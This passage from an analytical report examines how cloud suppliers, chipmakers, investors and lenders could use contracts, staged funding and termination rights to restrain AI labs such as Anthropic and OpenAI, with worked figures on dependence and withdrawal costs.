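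Termination is slower and harder to reverse. Amazon's standard terms give a customer 30 days to remedy a serious breach before Amazon can end the agreement for it. A lab could use those days to copy its models to another company's data centre, though it would still need chips there to run them. By terminating, the supplier would give up years of guaranteed payments unless it could prove the breach and recover the money as damages.

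### The SpaceXAI exception

One supplier can cancel its agreements with Anthropic even if Anthropic has not breached them. SpaceXAI, the SpaceX subsidiary that develops the Grok models, rents Anthropic capacity in its Colossus data centres. Zinner reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion there over terms that run into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after an initial period, which ends in January 2027 for the first agreement and March 2027 for the second. SpaceX could therefore end the first around April 2027 and the second by about the end of June.

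The short notice was SpaceX's idea. Elon Musk described the original deal in May as a 180-day lease and wrote that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's", Gizmodo reported. He said SpaceX might need the computers back, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

Musk has also linked the supply of chips to Anthropic's conduct. He wrote that he had agreed to lease Colossus 1 after spending time with senior Anthropic staff and being impressed by their efforts to make Claude good for humanity. He added that SpaceX reserved the right to reclaim the computers if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". The software developer Simon Willison presumed that Musk would decide what counts as harm, and called this a new supply risk for Anthropic. It is unclear whether the contract contains such a right, and the companies' press release did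 not mention it, according to Fortune (2026). The right would matter less from early 2027, when SpaceX can give 90 days' notice for any reason, though a right to reclaim the computers immediately would still be stronger.

By July Musk was promising not to use this power. When someone on X, his social network, suggested that he could kill Anthropic, he replied that he would never cut the company off (Washington Examiner, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*, 2026). Changes to the contract are better evidence than such promises, which are easy to make. In June the price was $1.25 billion a month, and either side could give notice after three months. By October Anthropic was to pay about two and a half times as much, and Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, found that the earliest date for giving notice had moved from August to January. These changes made both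 companies more dependent on the arrangement.

SpaceX needs the money, since a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter, or about $5.0 billion. At $3.1 billion a month, that customer would pay $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly half of SpaceX's revenue if its other sales stayed the same. Yet SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because computing for advanced AI was scarce. SpaceX had a reason to play down its dependence, since a company must file any contract on which its business substantially depends. If the claim is true, SpaceX could leave the contract and replace the revenue.

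The supplier with the most freedom to act therefore also owns a competing lab. Musk could gain from weakening Anthropic even if its leaders had done nothing wrong, and they could dismiss his accusations as rivalry. Any chips he took back could also go to Grok, so restraining Anthropic's leaders might strengthen Musk.

### The hold-up problem

Economists call it hold-up when one party commits itself to a deal and the other then uses the first party's dependence to extract better terms. Oliver Williamson made the problem central to *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). Before two companies sign a contract, each can usually choose among several partners. Once they have built equipment or written software for each other, leaving becomes expensive, and each can exploit the other's reluctance to start again.

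Suppose a cloud company spends $10 billion on a data centre for a lab that is expected to pay $12 billion in rent. No other tenant would pay more than $7 billion. Without a binding minimum payment, the lab could wait until the building was finished and then threaten to leave unless the rent fell to $8 billion. The cloud company would accept, because $8 billion is better than $7 billion, and would lose $2 billion on the project. If it foresaw this, it would not build the data centre. A take-or-pay contract prevents this by making the lab owe $12 billion even if it leaves.

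The contract also protects the lab. Suppose the lab has adapted its software to the cloud company's chips and would lose $3 billion by moving. The cloud company might threaten to stop service unless the lab paid an extra $2 billion. But stopping would breach the contract and release the lab from the $12 billion. The cloud company would be left with the $7 billion tenant and lose $5 billion, so the lab has good reason to doubt the threat.

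This protection weakens when chips are scarce. If another tenant would also pay $12 billion, the cloud company loses no rent by cutting off the lab. It might still owe the lab damages, but the lab would have lost its computers when replacements were hardest to find. SpaceX described such a market to the regulator, and from 2027 it can stop supplying computers without breaching its contract.

Take-or-pay terms are therefore a mixed blessing for anyone who hopes that suppliers will restrain an executive. They give the supplier a steady income, which is an incentive to overlook bad conduct. They also penalize a supplier that cuts off a lab without proof, whether out of greed or concern for the public. By Sean's calculation, Anthropic accounts for $110 billion, or about 19%, of the future orders on the books of Amazon's cloud division, so Amazon would need strong evidence before putting that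 much at risk.

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argue that no contract can cover every event, and that an asset's owner decides how to use it in events the contract doesn't cover. They call this power residual control. A hosting contract will specify chips, prices and delivery dates, but probably not what happens if the tenant's chief executive tries to escape the courts. In that case, the data centre's owner could turn off the machines first and argue about damages afterwards. A court might order the owner to turn them back on, but even a few days' interruption could matter.

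In Grossman and Hart's model, control over an asset improves the owner's bargaining position, and the owner uses it to get a larger share of the profits. This suggests that a supplier that could halt a lab's work would be more likely to ask for higher rent or more shares than for a change in how the lab uses its models. An executive seeking dominance might gladly agree to those terms.

### What a withdrawal would cost

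The commitments are easier to compare as yearly amounts. Each cloud company's figure is an average, the contract minimum divided by the contract's length in years, while SpaceXAI's is twelve months at the full rate.

**Anthropic's four largest disclosed cloud contracts, as yearly amounts**

| Supplier | Total | Term | Per year | Share of the four | Disclosed ways to end it early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
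| Google | at least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5bn | 23% | Anthropic, if Google leaves a serious breach unremedied |
| Amazon | at least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0bn | 15% | Anthropic, if Amazon leaves a serious breach unremedied |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7bn | 9% | Anthropic, for a serious unremedied breach or undelivered capacity |
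| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5bn | into 2029 | $37.2bn | 52% | Either side, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

SpaceXAI accounts for about half of the yearly total, which is consistent with the two companies' third-quarter results. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure in that quarter, and SpaceX received about $5.0 billion from its largest customer, equal to 51% of Anthropic's spending.

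These estimates of the loss from a withdrawal assume that every dollar spent on computing supports the same amount of revenue. In the third quarter Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion, or $1.72 for each dollar it spent on computing. If SpaceXAI left and Anthropic found no replacement for a year, Anthropic would lose about $64 billion of revenue and save $37 billion of rent, leaving it about $27 billion worse off. On the same assumptions, losing Amazon's $11 billion of capacity would leave it about $8 billion worse off.

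If each supplier could rent out three-quarters of the capacity again at the old price, SpaceX would lose about $9 billion in rent to inflict a $27 billion loss on Anthropic. Amazon would lose less than $3 billion in rent, but it also owns about 1.9 billion Anthropic shares, worth $158 billion at the offering price. If the news cut the share price by 10%, Amazon would lose another $16 billion. Its total loss would then be more than twice the $8 billion loss it inflicted on Anthropic's business. SpaceX has less reason to hesitate because it was not among the suppliers that bought Anthropic shares in November.

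The fall in the share price would also hurt Anthropic's founders, whom Amazon was trying to influence. They own about 1.7 billion shares between them and would lose about $14 billion. This loss would matter much less to an executive seeking dominance than to an ordinary one.

Dollars are only a rough measure of capacity. Under the June terms, Anthropic paid SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips, or roughly $3,800 each. Google agreed that same month to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips, or roughly $8,400 each. Google was presumably getting newer and faster chips, but the difference in price doesn't measure the difference in speed. The Amazon and Google figures are also only minimums. Each company is due to supply up to about 5 gigawatts, which would cost far more than $11 billion or $16.5 billion a year at SpaceX's prices. As their data centres open, SpaceXAI's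 share of Anthropic's computing should fall.

Only about a quarter of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, and research took much of the rest. The assumption that all computing earns the same revenue overlooks this split. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion answering customers' requests, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Zinner puts its total computing and infrastructure costs for that period at 55% of revenue, or about $9 billion.

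If suppliers withdrew half of a lab's chips, an ordinary chief executive would cut research and keep serving customers. One who was secretly seeking dominance could instead turn customers away and keep the remaining chips for the lab's strongest model. The company would lose money quickly, but the secret project might not slow down at all. Suppliers would therefore have to withdraw far more capacity to stop the project than to win a price dispute.

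### Several clouds and several kinds of chip

Anthropic reduces its dependence on any one supplier by spreading its work across different types of chip. According to the prospectus passages in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026), its models run on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from NVIDIA and AMD, and the company manages them all "as a single, fungible pool". Software that Anthropic spent years building assigns each task to a suitable chip and could move urgent tasks to another data centre if one closed.

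This arrangement also makes a partial cut-off harder. Suppose Google wanted to stop a dangerous training run but leave hospitals and banks with access to Claude. Even if Google knew which of its machines the training run was using, Anthropic could move the training to Amazon's chips and customers' requests to Google's. Google would then have to cut off the customers too or give up.

Labs still can't switch suppliers freely. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work in sync, while a lab can answer customers' questions on separate groups of machines. Tom's Hardware describes Colossus 1 as a mix of chip generations that served SpaceX's training poorly but suited Anthropic's need to run finished models. Amazon remained Anthropic's main training partner in May, according to the release on GIC's website. If Amazon stopped providing computing power, Anthropic couldn't simply move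 its largest training runs to Colossus 1. Engineers also have to adapt and test a model's software for each type of chip, and the other suppliers must have spare capacity.

Smaller suppliers somewhat reduce Anthropic's dependence on competitors. Anthropic has contracts with the data-centre companies Nscale and Lambda, and has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). It also rents chips from Broadcom, which accepts notes in place of cash, and has started to lease data centres under a plan called Anthropic Direct. Forlini reports that outside companies will still secure the buildings and power and manage the sites. The plan makes Anthropic less dependent on competitors, but it adds landlords who could also refuse service.

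OpenAI has also spread its orders across several suppliers, after Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on new capacity. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts. Oracle has the largest share, at about $300 billion (about 41%), followed by Microsoft with $250 billion and Amazon with $138 billion. The remaining $42.4 billion is split between CoreWeave, which rents out NVIDIA chips, and Cerebras, which makes its own.

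Outsiders know even less about how these agreements might end. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, and the public documents behind $688 billion of its contracts contain no cancellation terms. The CoreWeave and Cerebras contracts allow partial cancellation. OpenAI and Oracle probably depend on each other, since every dollar that AIStockWire counts for Oracle comes from OpenAI. Oracle could badly harm OpenAI by withdrawing, but it would then have to find other customers for $300 billion worth of capacity.

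Suppliers could regain their leverage by acting together, but they would need to agree that the lab's leader was dangerous, and each would be tempted to keep supplying the lab and take the others' business. Without a government order, competitors that agree to stop serving a customer also risk breaking competition law. A supplier with evidence of a bid for dominance might therefore do better to take that evidence to the authorities than to other cloud companies.

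### When cloud companies have cut customers off

Cloud companies have sometimes withdrawn service because of a customer's conduct. The best-known case is Parler, a social network popular with the American right. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler that it would suspend the company's account late the next day. Amazon said that over the previous weeks it had reported to Parler 98 posts that encouraged violence, and that Parler had failed to deal with such material. Parler sued, arguing among other things that it was entitled to 30 days' notice. On 21 January a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore service. Parler found another host and returned after about five weeks offline.

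Microsoft acted more narrowly in 2025. That August, the Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September it announced that it had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity. Microsoft said it had examined its own business records, not the customer's data. The unit had reportedly moved its recordings elsewhere within days of the first news report, before Microsoft acted.

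Both companies were willing to enforce their rules against a customer that could fight back in court or in politics. Amazon's case shows that a supplier can act in little more than a day and that a court may not reverse the decision quickly. But Parler's posts were public, and Microsoft acted only after journalists had published their findings and employees had protested. A secret project inside a lab would leave no public evidence unless someone on the staff disclosed it.

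Cutting off Anthropic would do more damage than either earlier withdrawal, because a social network needs ordinary servers, which many companies rent out, while a lab needs enormous numbers of scarce chips. But Amazon would also have far more reason to hold back than it did with Parler, because it would risk its orders from Anthropic and its shares in the company. Parler was tiny beside Amazon, and Microsoft could disable a few of the Israeli unit's services without giving up its wider business in the country.

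## Staged funding, loans and guarantees

Backers often promise a lab a large sum and pay it in portions called tranches, each due only when a stated condition is met. A backer with tranches still to pay can threaten to withhold them, which is a quieter threat than turning off the lab's machines. The threat will sway an executive only if the contract allows the backer to refuse, the lab needs the money, and nobody else will supply it.

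### How staging lets a backer refuse

Venture capitalists pay in stages because a young company's prospects are hard to judge. The economist Paul Gompers examined 794 venture-backed companies in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (1995). He found that investors reconsidered their funding more often when a company spent heavily on research and had few physical assets to sell if it failed. Before each payment, they could inspect the company again and decide whether to stop funding it.

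Suppose a backer promises a lab $20 billion in four equal payments and may refuse any of them. Another investor would replace a missed payment, but at a share price 10% lower. To raise $5 billion, the lab would have to issue shares worth about $5.6 billion at the old price, so the refusal would cost its existing shareholders roughly $560 million. A lab that cares about money would make concessions worth up to that amount to avoid the refusal. If nobody else would invest and the lab couldn't pay its rent, the same refusal could bankrupt it. The backer has less left to withhold after each payment.

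Many contracts require the backer to pay once a condition is met, whatever it thinks of the lab's leaders. Such a conditional obligation differs from an option, which lets the backer decide whether to pay. *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, 2003) examined 213 venture investments and found that contracts commonly gave investors more control if a company did badly and founders more control if it did well. Those terms are reasonable protection against a failing business, but they would give investors less control over the executive best placed to bid for dominance, who probably runs a lab that is exceeding its targets.

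### Google's and Amazon's money for Anthropic

In March 2026 Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting Anthropic shares and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. According to Zinner, the additional money depends on conditions in certain computing agreements with third parties and on Anthropic's revenue over the preceding twelve months. Google can defer the part linked to revenue. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets, and it had drawn none of the additional money by the end of June.

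A twelve-month revenue target would be a slow check on an executive who misused the company's chips. Suppose Anthropic earned $17 billion a quarter for a year, and its leaders then took so many chips for a secret project that revenue halved. Three months later, revenue for the previous twelve months would have fallen by 12.5%, from $68 billion to $59.5 billion, and a company that had been well above its target might still meet it. The target also gives a lab's leaders a small financial reason to release a dangerous model, because holding it back would reduce revenue.

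Amazon's arrangement is closer to credit for buying Amazon's computing capacity. In its quarterly report of 30 April, Amazon (2026) described a facility of up to $20 billion from which Anthropic could at first draw nothing. Money becomes available as Amazon delivers the capacity, and Anthropic then decides whether to draw it. Zinner puts the remaining facility at $15 billion, released in steps of $5 billion. At the contract minimum of $11 billion a year, that would pay for about sixteen months of computing.

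The facility shrank because Amazon invested some of the money early. Amazon had an option to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic's later share sales, and any amount it invested this way reduced the facility. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* reports purchases of $10 billion in the second quarter, which is consistent with the $5 billion from April plus the full option. By 31 July the facility stood at $15.0 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. It expires in May 2029, 30 months after the public offering.

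Zinner describes the steps that release Amazon's funding as milestones for Anthropic to meet, while Amazon's report describes them as Amazon's own deliveries of computing capacity. If Amazon's description is right, Amazon could delay the funding by delivering late, which would leave Anthropic without both the chips and the cash. But Amazon would also wait longer for Anthropic's payments for that capacity. Amazon has no evident right to deliver the capacity on time and then withhold the funding because it distrusts Dario Amodei.

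Amazon's older loans to Anthropic are convertible notes, which can turn into shares on terms fixed in advance. Amazon invested $8.0 billion this way between 2023 and 2025. Before the public offering, $6.2 billion of interest-free loans remained unconverted because converting them would have taken Amazon above its 12% ownership cap. Amazon can waive that cap, and Google can waive its 14.99% cap, so neither gives Anthropic firm protection against a larger stake.

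When the convertible notes mature, Anthropic can repay them in cash, or Amazon can choose a set-off, deducting the debt from money it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. The set-off protects Amazon if Anthropic can't pay, but it would make a poor threat, because Amazon would give up most of the notes' value by collecting the principal instead of converting. At the end of March, Amazon valued its notes at $42.2 billion, of which $36.3 billion was unrealised gain.

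### Broadcom's notes

Broadcom, which helps design Google's TPU chips, has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to rent them. An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom quarterly fees under an equipment lease, and it can pay them by issuing notes instead of cash. Rijo reports that the agreement bars Broadcom from paying out any of the loan in cash, so an executive could not spend the money on something else.

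The notes carry 9% annual interest if Anthropic issues them in normal conditions and 13% if it issues them during what the contract calls a Breach Period. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter. If a $1 billion note ran for five years, the debt would grow to

$1bn × (1 + 0.09/4)^20 = $1.56bn

at the normal rate, or to $1.90 billion at the higher one. The notes could also convert into Anthropic shares.

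The higher rate alone is a small penalty. KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report, puts the five-year lease at $125.2 billion, or about $6.3 billion a quarter if the payments are even. If Anthropic paid one quarter's rent with notes during a breach, the extra four percentage points would cost it about $250 million over the following year.

The default terms pose a greater risk to Anthropic. It warned investors that certain payment or performance defaults could make a substantial part of the lease due immediately and limit its use of the notes to pay. If half of the lease remained and all of that fell due, Anthropic would owe about $63 billion. It has already put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more.

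This clause could hurt Anthropic more than losing any tranche from Google or Amazon. But Broadcom has no reason to invoke it if an executive pays the rent and keeps to the other terms of the lease. Broadcom would also hesitate because it expects Anthropic to become its largest computing customer in 2027. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that Broadcom's roles as supplier and financier create potential conflicts of interest, which could affect Anthropic's access to computing power.

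### The conditions on OpenAI's money

OpenAI's investors have used funding conditions to change the company's structure. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, and press reports said the investors could ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. At the time a nonprofit controlled OpenAI and capped what investors could earn, and the investors wanted OpenAI to remove the cap.

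SoftBank set a closer deadline when it agreed in March 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, part of which it planned to pass on to other investors. The first $10 billion would come that spring and the rest around the end of the year. If OpenAI had not restructured by 31 December, the total would fall to $20 billion. OpenAI finished restructuring on 28 October, after Microsoft consented, and SoftBank completed its payments in December.

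OpenAI could have lost $20 billion, three times the whole 2024 round, if it missed SoftBank's deadline, so it had a strong reason to restructure in time. This is good evidence that staged funding can influence how a lab organises itself. It is weaker evidence that investors can overcome a chief executive's resistance, because Altman and his colleagues had wanted to restructure before SoftBank set the deadline.

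The investors' condition that OpenAI loosen a limit on profit also worked against restraint. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control as well, but dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general also obtained safety commitments that the investors' funding terms had not required, including the power of a board committee to halt the release of a model.

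Amazon paid OpenAI $15 billion in early 2026 and promised another $35 billion. According to Amazon's quarterly report, the company could pay any of the $35 billion early, but had to pay the rest once OpenAI met specified milestones or listed its shares in the United States. The promise would lapse at the end of 2028. The press reported in February that one milestone might be artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most work as well as people. Such a condition would reward OpenAI for becoming more powerful.

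By the summer Amazon had no money left to withhold under this agreement. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* cites a Financial Times report of 31 July that Amazon had completed the investment. OpenAI had not listed its shares, so either it had met the milestones, which obliged Amazon to pay, or Amazon had chosen to pay early, giving up more than two years in which it might have withheld the money.

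### NVIDIA's shrinking promises

In September 2025 NVIDIA signed a non-binding letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), NVIDIA planned to pay in stages as up to 10 gigawatts of data centres equipped with its chips came into operation. It would have invested an average of $10 billion per gigawatt, and OpenAI would have qualified for each further payment by putting more NVIDIA chips into use.

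NVIDIA and OpenAI had still not signed a final agreement in December 2025, and NVIDIA warned its shareholders that it might never complete the investment. In February 2026 it instead put $30 billion into OpenAI's funding round. Amazon and SoftBank pledged $80 billion between them in the same round, so OpenAI was not short of money despite NVIDIA's smaller investment. When other investors supply enough money, a single backer can reduce its exposure without forcing a lab to change its plans.

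NVIDIA then considered guaranteeing OpenAI's lease on a vast data-centre campus in Ohio, which SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, is developing. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, which would mark its debt as relatively safe, so lenders wanted a financially stronger company to back the lease. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that NVIDIA might guarantee as much as $250 billion. NVIDIA's shares fell about 4.5% during that day's trading, according to Fortune (2026).

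Three weeks later the companies agreed on a guarantee of up to $105 billion (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026, *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*). *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) concludes that the promise shrank because the share price fell. The Journal's account supports this, reporting that NVIDIA changed the terms to address investors' concerns about its own risk. Shareholders did restrain NVIDIA's backing of OpenAI, but they were worried about losing money and had not objected to anything OpenAI might do with its models.

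Much of the cut also comes from postponing the guarantee for part of the site. The guarantee covers 4.25 of the site's 8 gigawatts of computing equipment, at about $24.7 billion a gigawatt. At that rate, covering the whole site would take about $198 billion, so leaving out the rest accounts for about $93 billion of the $145 billion difference between the first report and the final agreement. Universal Asset Owners (2026) quotes NVIDIA's regulatory filing, under which NVIDIA can extend its support to the remaining capacity at its sole discretion.

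With that option, NVIDIA could tell OpenAI that it won't support the second half of the site while a particular executive remains in charge. OpenAI would then have to find another guarantor or pay more to borrow. The threat would affect only buildings that are years away, not the chips OpenAI already uses. The developers don't expect to finish even the first phase until 2028.

NVIDIA's existing guarantees give it a reason to protect OpenAI. Suppose the guaranteed minimum value of a lease is $20 billion. If OpenAI stopped paying and a replacement tenant's lease were worth only $14 billion, NVIDIA would owe the $6 billion difference. OpenAI has promised to reimburse any such payment, but it might repay little if it were bankrupt. If NVIDIA publicly accused OpenAI's leaders of wrongdoing, it could help cause the default it has guaranteed against. In exchange for this risk, NVIDIA obtained the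 exclusive right to supply the campus's AI computing equipment (NVIDIA, 2026).

### What the conditions ask for

**Disclosed or reported conditions on backers' funding and credit**

| Subject of the condition | Money or credit affected |
|---|---|
| Revenue | Google's further $20bn for Anthropic, of which $10bn remained after the offering |
| Chips and computing capacity | Google's further money, Amazon's $15bn and AMD's $5bn for Anthropic; NVIDIA's abandoned $100bn plan for OpenAI |
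| Payment and performance under a lease | Broadcom's $42bn of notes for Anthropic |
| Corporate restructuring | OpenAI's $6.6bn round of 2024; half of SoftBank's $40bn round of 2025 |
| Stock market listing | Amazon's $35bn for OpenAI, with unspecified milestones as an alternative |
| Safety | None of these |
| Limits on executives | None of these |

Most of these conditions release money when the lab grows, installs more chips or becomes easier to invest in. An executive who wanted to turn a technical lead into dominance would pursue many of the same milestones. None of the conditions requires the lab to develop AI more slowly, submit to a safety test or limit its chief executive's power.

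The parts of the contracts that outsiders can't see could still contain a safety condition. Rijo reports that the details Anthropic blacked out include chip prices, Google's revenue targets, the capacity units behind Amazon's payments and several conversion prices. Under US disclosure rules, Anthropic may leave out information only if the company treats it as private or confidential and it is not material, meaning it would not matter to a reasonable investor.

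This rule makes an undisclosed safety condition less likely. If Google could refuse $10 billion because Anthropic had broken a safety rule, investors would probably want to know. Anthropic would take a legal risk by concealing such a clause, although the company itself first decides what is material. The evidence on OpenAI is thinner because it has not published a prospectus, and Amazon has not named the milestones it agreed with OpenAI.

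Ordinary contract terms might also restrain an executive indirectly. Investment agreements usually require the company to make true statements about its business before each payment, and loan agreements often let a lender stop new advances after a serious breach of law. A backer could use such terms if prosecutors had charged the chief executive with hacking a government. The terms would be harder to use on suspicion alone, and a backer that wrongly refused to pay could owe damages.

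### Anthropic after its public offering

Before it listed its shares, Anthropic had to negotiate with a limited number of investors, who could ask for special terms. It now has access to a much larger pool of money. Two days before trading began, Anthropic expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Although the founders had kept a majority of the general vote, it sold far more shares than expected, at $83 each, and buyers did not demand more control in return for the higher price.

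Zinner puts Anthropic's proceeds from the offering, after fees and expenses, at about $117 billion. This includes some money that suppliers had already promised conditionally. Google's $10 billion purchase reduced its remaining commitment from $20 billion to $10 billion. The chip designer AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, and it paid $2.5 billion of that at the offering. Anthropic received this $12.5 billion at once and no longer has to meet the conditions for it.

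The offering made the remaining tranches less important. In October, Google, Amazon and AMD together could still withhold up to $40 billion, or 31% of the $131 billion that Anthropic then held by Mowshowitz's calculation. After the offering they could withhold up to $27.5 billion, or about 11% of the roughly $248 billion that Anthropic would have in cash and investments if it had spent nothing in the meantime.

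Anthropic had about $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. The new money alone would cover them 1.65 times:

$117bn ÷ $70.7bn = 1.65

If Anthropic used the new money for nothing else, it would have about $46 billion left even with no revenue. It has other costs, such as salaries, but it also has revenue. According to Rijo, its operating loss was only $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. A threat to withhold $5 billion or $10 billion would therefore have little effect on its computing plans over the next year.

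Anthropic's commitments are harder to cover over a longer period. Of the roughly $900 billion total, about $829 billion remains to be paid after September 2027. Paying that evenly until the Amazon contract ends in April 2036 would take about $97 billion a year, well above Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. Several large contracts end sooner, so annual payments will probably be higher at first. Anthropic must keep growing quickly or raise more money.

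Backers could therefore regain financial leverage if growth slowed, but mostly over a lab that was losing its lead. If Anthropic's models kept improving and customers kept paying, its leaders could fund a much larger project without more money from Google or Amazon, though they would still need those companies' computing capacity.

OpenAI hasn't gained this freedom. According to AllMind, it announced in June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus but that a listing "may be a while". Until then it must raise equity privately or borrow with the help of companies such as NVIDIA. A public offering would weaken these backers' control over its funding, as it did at Anthropic, but would leave its computing contracts in place.

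### Lenders and public shareholders

Banks and investment funds are also starting to finance the labs. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a company that the financiers set up to buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. The banks arranged debt with first claim on the assets, and the investment firm Blackstone committed to debt that ranks behind it. The new company owns the chips, so it might be able to take them back and rent them to someone else if Anthropic failed to pay.

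Lenders normally watch whether the borrower can pay, and they can demand financial reports or restrict further borrowing. They earn no more if the lab comes to dominate its market, so they have less reason than shareholders to welcome a reckless attempt to do so. But they have little reason to stop a profitable company that is meeting its obligations. Broadcom has further reduced the banks' risk by supporting the chips' resale value up to the amount of the first-ranking debt. Blackstone has more reason to watch Anthropic closely, because that support is not large enough to also cover the debt Blackstone holds.

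When there are more lenders, a lab that has quarrelled with one can more easily turn to another. NVIDIA has announced partnerships with six financial firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to attract more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure over time, though the companies still had to sign final agreements. If they raise the money, labs will depend less on any one financier, but NVIDIA will still influence which projects get its chips.

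Public shareholders who dislike what Anthropic is doing can sell their shares, but this takes no cash from the company. Anthropic received nothing when its shares rose to close at $88.91 on the second day of trading, and a fall would not have immediately cost it anything. A lower price matters when the company next sells stock. At $83 a share, Anthropic could raise $20 billion by issuing shares equal to about 1.9% of those outstanding. At half that price, it would have to issue about 3.7%. The founders would keep their 50.1% of the general vote in either case.

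A falling share price could do more harm through the staff, who own shares and might leave for a competitor. Executives of a public company must also report regularly to the public and can be held liable for misleading investors, legal duties that a private company can avoid more easily. If Anthropic's leaders concealed a costly project, shareholders could sue and the US Securities and Exchange Commission could investigate. Both would first need evidence that the project existed, and a lawsuit could take years.

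## Licences and consent rights: Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

For several years Microsoft had more leverage over OpenAI than any backer has had over Anthropic. It was OpenAI's largest investor and exclusive cloud partner, it could put OpenAI's models into its own products, and OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to change its corporate structure. Microsoft gave up most of this leverage in 2025 and 2026, and received shares, guaranteed orders and longer access to OpenAI's technology.

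Much of the record comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI, which a jury heard in spring 2026. Musk's lawyers chose many of the exhibits to support his claim that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the contract terms and sworn testimony are better evidence than the private emails.

### The terms of 2019 and 2023

At first OpenAI could easily replace Microsoft. In 2016 it left Amazon's cloud for Microsoft's, in return for a promised $50 million of computing over three years. A year later OpenAI wanted much more capacity for a project to master the video game Dota 2, and Microsoft declined to supply it because of the cost. OpenAI went to Google instead, according to GeekWire, which examined more than 200 of the court documents.

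In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option on a second billion. It received a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and became the company's exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI could no longer take its work elsewhere if Microsoft refused a request. OpenAI capped investors' profits, but Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, thought the cap was too high to matter much. She expected Microsoft to earn far more from Azure, its cloud business, than from the investment.

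The licence let Microsoft use OpenAI's models but not control what else OpenAI did with them. In an October 2020 text, Altman told Musk that Microsoft had received a copy of the language model GPT-3 for its own products and that OpenAI could still offer the model to everyone else. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) includes the text among its exhibits.

Microsoft used its position to push OpenAI to make money sooner. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, testified that in 2022 Altman considered a $100 million revenue target important for continued investment from Microsoft. OpenAI expanded its sales operation in response. After ChatGPT's success, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked Altman when OpenAI would start charging for it and advised him to do so soon.

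Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that a memo to Microsoft's board set a target return of $92 billion on its total investment of $13 billion. From 2025 the target would rise by 20% a year plus inflation, doubling in under four years. Microsoft could also place 20 engineers at OpenAI during the first three years. Nadella acknowledged that this would make one in ten engineers at OpenAI a Microsoft employee.

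OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, and Microsoft paid OpenAI part of what it earned by reselling OpenAI's products.

### The AGI clause

In 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies" (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The contract defined artificial general intelligence as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). Only OpenAI's board could declare that the company had built such a system. If it did, Microsoft could keep using the models it had but risked losing access to later ones (TechRepublic, *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*).

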